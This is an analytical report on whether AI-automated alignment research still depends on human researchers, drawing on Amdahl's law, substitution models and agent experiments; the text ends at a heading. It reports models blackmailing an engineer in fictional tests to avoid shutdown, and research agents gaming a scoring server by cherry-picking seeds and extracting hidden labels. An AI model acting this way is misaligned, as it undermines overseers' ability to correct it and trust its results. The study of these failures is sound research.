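# Human bottlenecks in automated alignment research, and why output may still depend on headcount

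## What the question is

Alignment research studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals and keep to the values that people want them to have. Until recently, people did nearly all of it. AI agents (AI models that work through long tasks on a computer with little help) now write much of the code and run many of the experiments, and in some projects also propose the ideas. Suppose two organizations each employ fifty equally skilled alignment researchers, but one can run twenty times as many agents. Does it produce twenty times as much alignment research?

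If agents can do every part of the work, the answer is close to yes, because the fifty people hardly add to the total. If each project needs human input several times, the organization with more agents may produce only a little more than the other, and most of its extra agents will have nothing useful to do. The same question applies to whole sectors. Frontier AI companies, the developers of the most capable models, can run far more agents than any university or nonprofit, but alignment researchers work in all of these places and in governments.

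### The work and its steps

*An Alien Mind* (2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, describes alignment as getting an AI to "try to do the right thing" by human standards, and divides it into two parts. Goal alignment means that the system tries to accomplish the goal someone has set for it. Value alignment means that it holds to broad principles when its instructions are unclear or in conflict, or when its situation is unlike those in its training.

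The daily work varies. Some researchers train a strong model using only the judgments of a weaker one, as a stand-in for a future in which people must supervise systems smarter than themselves. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave this problem, known as weak-to-strong supervision, to a team of agents. Other researchers try to work out what a feature inside a model represents. Some of the work is closer to philosophy. In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, Africa (2026) gives the example of defining "deceptive alignment" precisely enough that someone could write a test for it and be confident that the test measures the right thing. The term refers roughly to a model behaving well in order to hide aims of its own.

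To see where people come into such work, it helps to break it into tasks. Labor economists do this for the whole US economy with O\*NET, a database of about 1,000 occupations, but its entry for computer scientists is too coarse to tell one kind of AI research from another. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), from a research group that tracks AI progress, offers a finer list of more than sixty tasks at a frontier AI company, in six phases. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an account of how the company's own researchers use agents, adopts the same phases:

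- Decide: what to work on, what to continue and where to put resources
- Design: research ideas and engineering specifications
- Build: code and datasets
- Run: training and evaluation runs, and the hardware beneath them
- Analyze: experiments, models and outside work
- Communicate: findings, feedback and decisions

An Anthropic project on blackmail by AI models went through all six. In 2025 the company, which develops the Claude models, had reported that models from across the industry sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional dilemmas to avoid being shut down. Its Claude 4 models had other faults, such as a weakness for prompts that talk a model out of its rules, but *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) took blackmail as its case study. The team then needed a question that an experiment could answer, so it framed three rival explanations. Anthropic's training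 in good conduct might have rewarded the behavior by accident. Training in other skills might have produced it as a side effect. Or the safety training, which consisted almost entirely of conversations in which the model had no tools to act with, might have failed to prepare the model for the dilemmas, so that it fell back on how AIs behave in the fiction it was trained on.

For the design, Kutasov and colleagues chose to experiment mostly on two models whose initial training predated the blackmail report, so that neither could recognize the test. They then repeated the middle phases several times with different training data. In the first set, an AI faced a temptation much like those in the test and declined it. In a later set, a user faced the dilemma and the AI gave advice. Claude did much of the building. It invented scenarios, drafted and revised the user's message, wrote a reply, and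 rewrote it to fit the constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why.

In the runs that followed, training on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining temptation cut the rate of misbehavior only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included good reasons for declining, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of such examples lowered it to about 1%. The advice data did equally well with one twenty-eighth as much text. In the analysis, the team left out individual steps of the data pipeline and found that the final rewriting of replies accounted for most of the improvement, since the rate was 19% without it.

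By this point two methods had brought the score close to zero, and the score could not show which was better. Kutasov and colleagues judged that the blackmail was a symptom of a wider failure, and that training on near-copies of the test would probably fix only the blackmail. The advice data did better on a broader audit of the model's conduct. The team then tried teaching the constitution more directly, through documents and stories, and published the results.

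This project required decisions at the beginning, in the middle of the analysis, with the judgment about symptoms, and at the end, when the team chose what to try next. An organization that needs a person for such decisions needs that person several times per project.

Epoch AI also rates each task from 0 to 5 by how far current AI automates it. At 4, AI completes most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects and approves. At 5, AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement. A task rated 4 may take a small fraction of the human time it once took, but it still takes some, so an organization with ten times the agents needs more people to supervise and approve. The task more or less stops depending on headcount only at 5. The ratings are Epoch AI's own estimates, and it acknowledges that future systems might do research in ways that look nothing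 like the human workflow.

### AI labor, compute and sectors

AI labor is the research work that agents do. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, measures it in researcher-equivalents, the number of human researchers who would supply the same input. AI labor depends on the compute (computing power) available to run the agents and on the models' efficiency, so it can grow without more chips.

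Running time is a poor substitute for this measure. OpenAI calculated that by mid-August 2026 its research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labor, but an agent may do much more or much less in eight hours than a person does in a day. The puzzle's factor of twenty is modest compared with what may become possible. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate that once AI reaches expert level in this work at today's running costs, a single frontier developer's compute could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, whereas such companies now employ thousands of people.

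Training compute creates the models, inference compute runs them and so supplies AI labor, and experimental compute runs the experiments that a human or AI researcher has designed. If an agent had written the code for the blackmail project, its work would have used inference compute, while the fine-tuning runs it launched would have used experimental compute. The same chips can often serve all three uses. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) quotes Anthropic describing its compute as "a single, fungible pool".

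This report compares four sectors: frontier AI companies, governments, universities and nonprofits. The relevant quantity for each is the compute it has available for running AI researchers on alignment, which can be a small part of what it owns or rents. A company also needs compute to serve customers and to build stronger models. Gan's reference scenario assumes, for modeling purposes and not from measurement, that a frontier company puts 50% of its compute into making models more capable, 45% into serving customers and 5% into safety research. On those figures, a nonprofit that devoted all its compute to safety would have as much for that purpose as a company with twenty times its total. The company's 5% also has to cover experiments as well as running the AI researchers.

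### Two extreme predictions

The simplest forecast is that each sector will produce alignment research in proportion to that quantity. Call it the compute-share model:

$$s_i = \frac{C_i}{\sum_j C_j}$$

Here $s_i$ is sector $i$'s share of all alignment research, $C_i$ is the compute the sector has for running AI researchers, and the sum in the denominator runs over all sectors. For the two organizations in the puzzle, the formula gives the one with more compute 20/21, or about 95%, of their joint output.

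The formula has no term for people, so it can hold only if they are not a limiting input. An organization that doubled its agents and hired nobody would then double its research. Tadepalli objects to a similar assumption in the standard economic models of research, which add up all research effort into one quantity. These models imply that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and instead divides research into tasks that AI can perform and tasks that only humans can. More compute does not directly increase output on the human-only tasks.

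The compute-share model also makes two questionable assumptions. It assumes that every sector has equally good models and that output rises in proportion to AI labor, which will not happen if thousands of agents duplicate each other's work. Correcting these assumptions would change the size of the richer organization's lead, but would not by itself make output depend on headcount.

At the other extreme, output follows headcount. The two organizations then produce the same amount, because each has fifty people and every project has to wait for one of them. This can be true even if agents multiply each researcher's output many times over, but it requires that a fairly small number of agents is enough to keep a researcher fully occupied, and that both organizations have that many for each researcher.

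Wen and colleagues come close to stating both extremes within a few lines. They write that alignment progress today is "bottlenecked by human researchers", with far more promising directions than people to pursue them, and then introduce agents that turn "compute into alignment progress". The two statements are compatible because the agents' problem was outcome-gradable, meaning that a trusted measure could score any solution automatically. The agents could therefore try one idea after another without asking anybody whether the last had worked. The blackmail project also had an automatic score, but the team was not willing to trust it alone.

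Africa is closer to the headcount extreme. He divides alignment work into carrying out specified tasks, open-ended technical work within a known field, turning vague concerns into precise questions, and strategic judgment about which directions matter. He expects AI to take over nearly all of the first kind soon, and thinks the last two are the main bottleneck. As AI takes over execution, he thinks senior researchers who are good at setting directions will become more valuable, and there will be little reason to fund people mainly to implement other people's ideas.

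Most cases fall between these extremes. Where an organization falls depends on its human-only share, which is the fraction of research work, weighted by the labor it takes, that AI cannot do or is not allowed to do. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the largest speed-up that agents could bring for a given share.

### Where people may be the limit

Three steps are the main candidates for human bottlenecks. The first is choosing problems and directions, which takes research taste, the skill of judging what is worth pursuing before the results are in. The second is verification, which means establishing that a result is correct and that it bears on the problem it was meant to solve. The third is overseeing agents, since somebody may have to direct and watch them while they work. The amount of agent work an organization can use would then depend on its oversight capacity,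 which is how much its available people can keep up with.

AI companies name much the same steps. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says people are, for now, better at choosing which problems matter, judging which results to trust and recognizing when an approach has failed. It adds that human review will become the bottleneck if people cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it. At OpenAI, people still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results deserve more work. They also make the final decision to scale up, pause or release a system.

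Some items on these lists differ in kind. An organization may keep a person at a step because AI does it badly, which is a bottleneck of inability. It may also create a bottleneck of choice by keeping a person there because it wants someone to be accountable, or because it considers it unsafe to let AI systems direct the development of their successors. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga make a similar distinction in a taxonomy of tasks from 923 US occupations. They rate a task's cognitive difficulty separately from the practical obstacles to using AI for it and from the rules restricting that use. In AI research, spotting a dead end early is largely a matter of ability. Deciding to deploy a new model is at least partly a matter of choice, since a company could let an AI system decide tomorrow, even if it might decide badly. Pachocki argues for this kind of choice when he writes that the core challenge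 in automating AI research is to do it in a way that keeps people part of the process.

Bottlenecks of inability and bottlenecks of choice often overlap. A laboratory might insist on human approval of safety findings because it has no reliable way to tell whether an AI reviewer is honest, and it might drop the requirement if it found one. Better models reduce a bottleneck of inability in every sector that can get access to them, but a bottleneck of choice can persist however much the models improve, or end as soon as a manager changes a policy. It can also differ between sectors, since a government institute and a company may run the same model and still require very different amounts of human sign-off.

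## How a step that needs people limits the whole

In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out that some parts of a program have to run one after another, so adding processors speeds up only the other parts. This limit, known as Amdahl's law, also applies to a research project in which agents do some of the work and people do the rest.

### Amdahl's law

Take a project that lasts one year when people do everything. Let $h$ be the human-only share, so that the steps AI cannot or may not do last $h$ years and the other steps last $1-h$ years. If agents do those other steps $k$ times as fast, the project lasts $h + (1-h)/k$ years. The speed-up $S$ is the old duration divided by the new one:

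$$S = \frac{1}{h + \frac{1-h}{k}}$$

As agents get faster, the term $(1-h)/k$ shrinks towards zero and $S$ approaches $1/h$. If people still do 10% of the work, agents that are ten times as fast as people make the whole project 5.3 times as fast. Agents that are a hundred times as fast make it 9.2 times as fast, and agents that are a thousand times as fast make it 9.9 times as fast. Infinitely fast agents would make it 10 times as fast.

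Even a very small share of human-only work limits the overall speedup once the agents are fast. In *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, Gustafson (1988) considers a computer with 1,024 processors. It runs a program 91 times as fast as a single processor would if 1% of the program has to run in sequence, but only 24 times as fast if 4% does.

A tenfold gain is a gain per person, so total output still depends on the number of researchers. Fifty researchers who each get ten times as much done produce what 500 would have produced without AI, and a hundred produce what 1,000 would have. An organization with fifty researchers cannot produce more than 500 would have without AI, however many agents it runs.

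Consider again the two organizations with fifty researchers each, one of which has twenty times as many agents. Suppose the poorer one's agents do their part of the work 20 times as fast as people would, and the richer one's do it 400 times as fast. With a human-only share of 10%, the overall speed-ups are 6.9 and 9.8, so twenty times as many agents produce about 42% more research. The poorer organization could catch up by hiring 21 more people, if it kept the same number of agents per person.

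### When AI labor can partly replace people

Amdahl's law assumes that every project needs the same amount of each human step, however fast the other steps become. Real research is more flexible. A researcher who would once have thought hard about which of twenty training datasets to try can now have agents try all twenty. Trying them all replaces some of the judgment, but someone still has to decide whether the score used to rank the datasets is meaningful.

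Economists measure this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$. If one input becomes 1% cheaper relative to another, a cost-minimizing producer will use about $\sigma$% more of it relative to the other. At $\sigma = 0$, the inputs must be used in fixed proportions. Between 0 and 1, they are complements, so adding more of one helps less and less as the other runs short. Above 1, they are substitutes, and enough of the plentiful input can make up for almost any shortage of the scarce one.

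Tadepalli builds this idea into a model of AI research. Research consists of a continuous range of tasks, weighted by the labor they take. The symbols are:

- $L$: the number of human researchers
- $X$: AI labor, in researcher-equivalents
- $\alpha$ (alpha): the share of tasks that AI can do, so that $1-\alpha$ is the human-only share
- $\sigma$: the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which the model takes to lie between 0 and 1
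- $R$: research capacity, the effective amount of research effort, in units such that $R = L$ when there is no AI

People can work on any task, and AI only on its share $\alpha$. On a task that both can do, one researcher-equivalent of AI labor is as good as one person. The formula for capacity uses $X/\alpha$ and $L/(1-\alpha)$, which measure how much labor each task gets when AI and people keep to separate tasks. It also uses $\theta$ (theta), short for $(1-\sigma)/\sigma$, which is larger the less flexible the recipe is. If the organization puts everybody where they add most, its capacity is

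$$R = \left(\alpha \left(\frac{X}{\alpha}\right)^{-\theta} + (1-\alpha)\left(\frac{L}{1-\alpha}\right)^{-\theta}\right)^{-1/\theta} \quad \text{when } \alpha \le \alpha^*$$

$$R = L + X \quad \text{when } \alpha \ge \alpha^*, \qquad \text{where } \alpha^* = \frac{X}{L+X}$$

The threshold $\alpha^*$ is AI's share of all available labor. With 50 people and 450 researcher-equivalents of AI labor, it is 0.9. Suppose AI can do 95% of the tasks. If people worked only on the remaining 5%, each of their tasks would get more labor than each task done by AI, so some people move to tasks that AI can also do. Once labor is spread evenly across all the tasks, one more person adds exactly as much as one more researcher-equivalent of AI, and capacity is 500.

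Now suppose AI can do only 80% of the tasks. All fifty people work on the other 20% and still cannot keep up, while all the AI labor goes to the tasks it can do. The longer formula then applies, and at $\sigma = 0.5$ it gives a capacity of 450, with some of the AI labor wasted.

More AI labor would help, but only up to a point. When $\sigma$ is below 1, the exponent on $X$ is negative, so the term containing $X$ shrinks towards zero as AI labor grows. What remains is a ceiling:

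$$\bar{R} = L\,(1-\alpha)^{-\frac{1}{1-\sigma}}$$

With 90% of the tasks automated, the ceiling is 10 times $L$ when $\sigma$ is close to 0, as in Amdahl's law. It is 100 times $L$ at $\sigma = 0.5$, and about 370 times $L$ at $\sigma = 0.61$, the value that Tadepalli uses. Amdahl's tenfold limit is the most pessimistic case the model allows, and even a little flexibility between tasks raises it a great deal. But the ceiling is proportional to $L$ in every case, so an organization that has reached its ceiling still has to double its headcount to double its research, even if that ceiling is 370 times $L$.

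### How much one more researcher adds

The headcount elasticity is the percentage rise in research capacity from 1% more researchers, with AI labor held fixed. To get it from the formula, call the term containing AI labor $A$ and the term containing people $N$, so that $R = (A+N)^{-1/\theta}$. Taking logarithms and differentiating with respect to $\ln L$ brings down an exponent of $-\theta$ from inside $N$, which cancels the exponent outside the brackets. The result is a simple fraction:

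$$\varepsilon_L = \frac{N}{A+N} \quad \text{when } \alpha \le \alpha^*, \qquad \varepsilon_L = \frac{L}{L+X} \quad \text{when } \alpha \ge \alpha^*$$

The percentage rise from 1% more AI labor is whatever is left over, $1-\varepsilon_L$, because doubling both inputs doubles capacity. Below the threshold the fraction can also be written as

$$\varepsilon_L = \left(\frac{R}{\bar{R}}\right)^{\theta}$$

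so the headcount elasticity depends on how close the organization has come to its ceiling. At $\sigma = 0.5$ the exponent is 1, and an organization at half its ceiling has a headcount elasticity of exactly one half.

The table shows this for a human-only share of 10%. Each cell gives capacity as a multiple of the number of researchers, with the headcount elasticity in brackets.

| AI labor per researcher | $\sigma$ near 0 | $\sigma = 0.5$ | $\sigma = 0.61$ |
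|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 (0.20) | 5 (0.20) | 5 (0.20) |
| 100 | 10 (1.00) | 55 (0.55) | 68 (0.34) |
| 1,000 | 10 (1.00) | 93 (0.93) | 207 (0.69) |
| 10,000 | 10 (1.00) | 99 (0.99) | 315 (0.91) |

The elasticity is near one when there is hardly any AI labor and people do everything, and also when there is so much AI labor that the tasks only humans can do limit output. It is near zero when AI can do almost every task and supplies most of the labor, but the tasks it cannot do are not yet the bottleneck.

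The elasticity therefore first falls and then rises as an organization adds agents. With 10% of tasks left to people, it starts at one, drops to 0.1 when there are nine researcher-equivalents of AI labor per person, and then climbs back towards one. While people hardly seem to matter, an organization could conclude that only compute matters, then find a few years later that its new agents add very little. Adding agents cannot bring the elasticity below the share of tasks left to people, which falls only if the organization automates more of the tasks.

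### What is known about the elasticity of substitution

Nobody has estimated $\sigma$ between research tasks. Tadepalli borrows 0.61 from Epoch AI's model of how automation affects the economy, and two other growth models use 0.5 and 0.67. All three values come from evidence about how capital replaces labor in the economy at large, which may have little to do with research. Epoch AI's model allows a range from 0.17 to 0.83. With 90% of tasks automated, the ceiling would be between 16 and about 760,000 times headcount across that range. Capacity could not reach the upper figure in practice, because it can never exceed $L + X$, but the lower figure would limit it very soon.

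Figures on researchers' productivity may not narrow the range much. *Uplift is insensitive to σ, assuming ~8× code output*, a calculation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, assumes that researchers produce eight times as much code as before. If coding and other work are complements, researchers will have moved some time away from coding, so coding itself must have sped up more than eightfold, but the extra code is worth less to them. If the two are substitutes, some of the extra code comes from spending more hours on it, and each gain in speed is worth more. The effects nearly cancel, and overall productivity rises by a factor of about 2.8 whatever the value of $\sigma$, the number that determines how high the ceiling is.

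In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) made the best-known attempt to measure an elasticity in AI research directly. They collected data on staff, wages, computing prices and compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, for a total of 27 observations, each covering one firm in one year. A firm that minimizes costs should use more compute per employee when wages rise relative to the price of compute, and the size of that response gives the elasticity.

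Whitfill and Wu's baseline estimate of the elasticity of substitution between compute and labor is 2.58, which would make the two strong substitutes. But frontier models grew over the period, so a test at close to full scale needed more compute. They therefore ran a second version that measures compute by how many such tests it is enough for, and the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra labor achieves nothing without extra experiments.

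The two estimates conflict because they measure compute differently. Firms spent a growing share of their money on compute. Raw computing became much cheaper relative to wages, so by that measure the growing share is what one would expect if compute substitutes for labor. A frontier-scale experiment became more expensive relative to wages, so by that measure it is what one would expect if firms could not do without compute. The data are too weak to decide which description is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute by firm and year, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute. This amounts to assuming that the number of frontier-scale experiments a firm could run never changed, and they warn that it could make the estimate based on frontier-scale experiments badly wrong. In a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, Whitfill also agreed that changes over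 time in the cost of expanding the workforce would bias the result.

Even a perfect version of this estimate would not supply the $\sigma$ in Tadepalli's formula. Whitfill and Wu count human and AI researchers together as "cognitive labor" and estimate how far that labor can make up for a shortage of experimental compute. Tadepalli's $\sigma$ measures how far the tasks AI does can make up for a shortage of people on the tasks it cannot do. The two values could easily differ. For example, a thousand agents might design experiments that yield much more information, yet be no help in deciding whether the results matter for alignment.

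### Why scarce experiments do not favor headcount

If Whitfill and Wu's second estimate is right, an organization short of experimental compute gains nothing from more agents or more people, because its output depends on how many experiments it can run. Such a shortage would shift alignment research towards the sectors that have the most chips for experiments. Tadepalli's model leaves out experimental compute, so its ceiling reflects only the limit that people impose.

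In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) treat human labor, experimental compute and inference compute as separate possible bottlenecks. They note that if inference compute grows much faster than the number of people, a shortage of labor makes further inference compute less valuable. Knowing that AI research has a bottleneck is therefore of little use for predicting sector shares unless one also knows which input is short.

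A shortage of experiments may limit alignment research less than it limits frontier model development. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) reports an informal poll of six AI safety researchers. The median respondent expected to work only 1.18 times as fast with ten times the compute, and 0.6 times as fast with a tenth of it. In a Twitter poll with 185 responses, the median answer for ten times the compute was a speed-up of between 1.2 and 2 times. These are guesses from small and unrepresentative groups, made before agents could run long series of experiments on their own. A researcher with a hundred agents launching training runs overnight might answer differently today.

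### The dispute over AI 2027

*Takeoff Forecast* is a companion to AI 2027, a scenario in which AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence in less than a year. It predicts that AI will multiply the pace of progress in AI software by about 5 once it can do all the coding, by 25 once it can do the whole job of the best human researcher, and eventually by 2,000. In *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (2025), Steve Newman objected that gains of this size require AI to speed up practically every detail of the work.

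Kokotajlo and Lifland accept part of this reasoning. In their forecast, coding becomes about 100 times as fast but research as a whole only 5 times as fast, because people still have to discuss results and choose the next experiment, and experiments take time to run. Some of the overall gain comes from using faster coding to save scarce compute. Agents can look for bugs before an experiment starts, watch it as it runs, and stop it as soon as the answer is clear.

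They reject the stronger claim that a task taking 10% of researchers' time limits the total gain to a factor of ten. They imagine an AI that is far better than people at choosing experiments but no help in running them, which takes half of researchers' time. Amdahl's law would limit the gain to a factor of two. But if researchers learn several times as much from each experiment as before, progress can more than double even though experiments take just as long to run.

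Newman replied that this treats progress as the product of two factors, speed and quality of choice, but AI development includes many other activities, such as cleaning data, designing evaluations and managing training runs. In the comments, he imagined 200 activities, each at least 0.1% of the work. If AI is superhuman at 190 of them but helps little with the other ten, those ten make up at least 1% of the work, so progress can speed up at most 100 times. He conceded that the example was too simple, because choosing experiments very well can compensate for some weaknesses elsewhere.

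This is largely a disagreement about $\sigma$ in Tadepalli's formula. If progress is a product of factors, $\sigma$ equals 1 and there is no ceiling, because a large enough gain in one factor makes up for stagnation in another. Newman's ten stubborn activities imply a $\sigma$ closer to 0. Choosing experiments well probably compensates for a lot of slow coding, but it is harder to see how it compensates for a shortage of people to check the conclusions.

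The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied to Newman that the scenario defines its milestones by the weakest ability that would otherwise limit progress. A "superhuman AI researcher" has to beat people at whatever task would have been the bottleneck, so by definition no human-only tasks remain. Another reply in the thread added that if AI only matches people on the hardest activities but works 30 times as fast, those activities speed up 30 times, so any remaining limit would have to come from compute. In *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"*, Newman withdrew the claim that Amdahl's law would slow progress after each milestone. He still doubted that AI would soon master messy tasks whose results are hard to verify, and that the promised speed-ups were possible with fairly fixed supplies of compute, data and human experts.

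Greenblatt's argument from definitions is sound, but it applies only once AI can do everything the milestone covers. Before then, some tasks still need people, and the scenario's own team has become more cautious about that period. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) puts the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the team's earlier models did, in significant part because it assumes smaller speed-ups before that point. Greenblatt's argument also covers only what AI is able to do, so it doesn't address bottlenecks that remain because people choose to keep humans involved.

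### Does the human part grow with the work?

Amdahl's law gives the maximum speedup for a project of fixed size. An organization with more agents might instead attempt larger projects, and the human part of the work might or might not grow with project size.

Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, argues that it does. The model treats a task as a series of $E$ decisions, of which a fraction $\nu$ (nu) are novel, meaning that the agent cannot reliably guess what the person wants. People have to specify those decisions, check the output, correct errors and divide the task into pieces that agents can handle. The total human effort is

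$$H = (\nu + c_v + c_c + c_d)\,E$$

where $c_v$, $c_c$ and $c_d$ are the costs per decision of checking, correcting and dividing up. Better agents make the sum in brackets smaller, but a task twice as large still takes twice the human effort. To break that link, all four terms have to reach zero.

The need for human checks can limit a project even as agents become more reliable. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 100 steps without an error only about 37% of the time. For an 80% chance of no errors between checks, a person has to check its work about every 22 steps. If the agent is right 99.9% of the time, a check is needed only about every 223 steps, but a project ten times as long still needs as many checks as before.

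In Liang's simulations, a more capable agent with the same fraction of novel decisions cuts human effort from 0.84 to 0.36 units per decision. In another simulation, where the agent correctly infers 99% of what the person wants, effort falls to 0.06, nearly all of it checking. In both, human effort stays proportional to the size of the task. The model assumes this proportionality, as Liang says, so the simulations aren't evidence for it, but they do show how much output per person can rise while it holds. If every unit of research takes $c$ units of human effort, an organization's output cannot exceed the effort its people can supply divided by $c$. Better agents lower $c$ everywhere, but output remains proportional to the number of people.

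Liang also lists the conditions under which the result fails. With automatic tests or formal proofs, checking could take almost no effort. An agent that learned during a task what its user wanted would need less and less guidance, so human effort would grow much more slowly than the task. Liang considers this the most likely way for the model to be wrong.

Gustafson had raised the opposite possibility decades earlier. At Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, three programs with between 0.4% and 0.8% of their work in sequence ran on 1,024 processors. Amdahl's formula predicts speed-ups of roughly 110 to 200, but the programs ran between 1,016 and 1,021 times as fast. The scientists had not given the bigger machine the same problem. They had used it for finer and longer simulations, and the sequential parts, such as loading the program, took no longer than before. If the machine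 spends a fraction $s'$ of its running time on sequential work, then $N$ processors do

$$s' + (1-s')\,N$$

times as much work as one processor could do in the same time. With $s' = 0.1$ and $N = 1{,}000$, that is about 900, where Amdahl's formula with the same 10% gives 9.9.

The two formulas disagree less than they seem to, because they measure the sequential fraction differently. In an example from *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law*, ten processors spend 60% of the elapsed time on sequential work. Putting 60% into Amdahl's formula gives a speed-up of 1.6, while Gustafson's gives 4.6. But a single processor would take ten times as long on the parallel part, so the sequential part would be only 13% of its work, and with 13% Amdahl's formula also gives 4.6. It is easy to put the wrong fraction into Amdahl's formula for research too. If human steps take up 60% of the time on a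 project that already uses fast agents, they would take up much less than 60% if people did all the work, and the formula needs that lower share. The 60% does determine how much more can be gained, since even infinitely fast agents would now shorten the project only by a factor of 1.7.

The remaining disagreement is over whether the amount of human work stays fixed as the research expands. It stays roughly fixed on an outcome-gradable problem, such as the one Wen and colleagues gave their agents, because people choose the problem and the measure only once. If a person has to interpret each result, the human work grows as Liang describes.

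Organizations with many agents and few people thus have a reason to move towards problems they can score automatically, and their output on those problems may rise nearly in step with compute. This makes up for slower progress elsewhere only if the extra work is valuable enough. Sandia's scientists wanted finer simulations, so the larger problem was also more useful to them. But an alignment team that runs ten thousand variations on an automatically scored problem may learn little about questions it can't score that way, such as whether a model will keep behaving well once nobody is testing it.

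## Experiments in which AI agents did alignment research

The most direct test of whether compute can replace alignment researchers is to give agents a problem and let them work on it without human help. Anthropic published two large experiments of this kind in 2026, and other groups ran similar ones. In all of them, people chose the problem and decided how to score it before the agents started, so the results depend on human work.

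### A weak teacher and a strong student

In April, Wen and colleagues gave their agents two small open models, a "teacher" with about half a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and a "student" with about four billion. In the main version of the task, a model reads two chatbot replies and predicts which one people preferred. The teacher labels a set of examples, some of them incorrectly, and the student is trained on those labels. A student that copies the teacher also copies its mistakes, so a good training method has to draw on what the student has already learned.

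The score is called performance gap recovered, or PGR:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{a_{\text{student}} - a_{\text{teacher}}}{a_{\text{ceiling}} - a_{\text{teacher}}}$$

Here $a_{\text{teacher}}$ is the teacher's accuracy, $a_{\text{student}}$ is the student's accuracy after training with the method under test, and $a_{\text{ceiling}}$ is the student's accuracy after training on correct labels. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%, a method that brings the student to 75% has a PGR of 0.75.

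A program can compute this score only because the researchers have the correct labels and hide them from the agents. People supervising a system smarter than themselves would have no such labels. Turning this problem, which nobody can grade in real life, into an outcome-gradable one took human work. Wen and colleagues built datasets of chat preferences, math answers and code, and removed patterns that would give the answers away. In the coding data, for instance, they balanced correct and incorrect solutions at every level of difficulty, so that a model could not do well just by noticing which questions were hard.

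Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel, each in its own sandbox (an isolated computing environment). They shared a forum for findings and a store of code, and could send predictions to a scoring server as often as they liked. Nobody prescribed a workflow. In earlier trials, a fixed sequence of steps made the agents do worse because it led them to start full experiments before running small tests of the assumption behind an idea.

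Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, using 800 agent-hours at a total cost of about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

The comparison somewhat favors the agents. Two people working eight hours a day for a week put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total, and they were adapting published methods rather than inventing new ones. The agents also had unlimited submissions, so they could keep whatever happened to score well on the test data. These advantages still seem unlikely to explain a gap this large.

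One of the methods the agents found, with a PGR of 0.78, trusts the teacher more on some kinds of examples than on others. It first asks the untrained student which of two replies is better, using several wordings and both orders of the replies. It then estimates how often the teacher is right on each kind of example, based on the teacher's confidence, the student's prediction, how stable that prediction is, and whether the two models agree. Using Bayes' rule, it combines this estimate with the student's prediction to get a probability for each label. Suppose the student gives reply A a 20% chance of being better, the teacher picks A, and the teacher is right 60% of the time on such examples. The combined probability of A is then about 27%, so the label still favors reply B. The student trains on these probabilities, and the method repeats the estimate twice, each time with the newly trained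 student's predictions.

Wen and colleagues could follow such methods without much trouble. Understanding and verifying the methods took them far less time than inventing them would have.

### Starting directions, transfer and cheating

The researchers gave each of the nine agents a different, deliberately vague suggestion to start from, such as using interpretability tools (which examine a model's inner workings) or giving some training examples more weight. Without these suggestions, the agents soon converged on a few ideas, such as training the student on its own predictions. They still reached almost three times the human score, or somewhat below 0.7, according to Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). The nine short suggestions therefore raised the score by about 0.3.

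This is a large benefit for very little human time, but it may have come more from the variety of the suggestions than from any insight in them. The agents did much worse when Claude wrote a large pool of more detailed ideas in advance for them to work from. Those ideas again clustered around a few approaches, and many that sounded principled didn't work.

Wen and colleagues next tried two of the best methods on the math and coding data, adjusting the settings but not the methods. The top method reached 0.94 on math, which is good evidence that its original score was not just luck. On code it reached 0.47, about twice the best human result. The other method reached 0.75 on math but worsened performance on code. It relied heavily on the student's untrained guesses, which are much poorer for code.

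A trial at production scale went less well. The researchers took the method that weighs the teacher's reliability and used it to train Claude Sonnet 4 on data about which replies people find helpful. The gain was 0.5 points, which is within the noise. The untrained model's preferences between replies were too weak to correct any labels, perhaps because the researchers asked it only for a one-letter answer. Anthropic calls this method the agents' most effective, but its PGR of 0.78 was well below the best. One trial of one method is weak evidence of how often such ideas would transfer, although Wen and colleagues think their agents' ideas tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data at hand.

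The agents also exploited flaws in the scoring. On math, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, which made the teacher unnecessary. On code, agents wrote tests and ran the solutions to see which worked. Some trained the same model with many random seeds and kept the one that happened to score highest. Others extracted hidden labels from the scoring server by changing a single prediction, submitting both versions and comparing the scores. They did this only for the five examples they were least sure about.

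The researchers had predicted none of this. When they patched the environment, the agents found new exploits, and limiting submissions helped only when the limit was as strict as about ten in hundreds of hours. Testing on data from a different source missed some shortcuts because the same patterns held there. The researchers detected and disqualified the offending entries, so people were needed after the runs as well as before them. Wen and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and carrying out ideas to designing evaluations whose scores agents can improve without overfitting.

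### Ten known alignment failures

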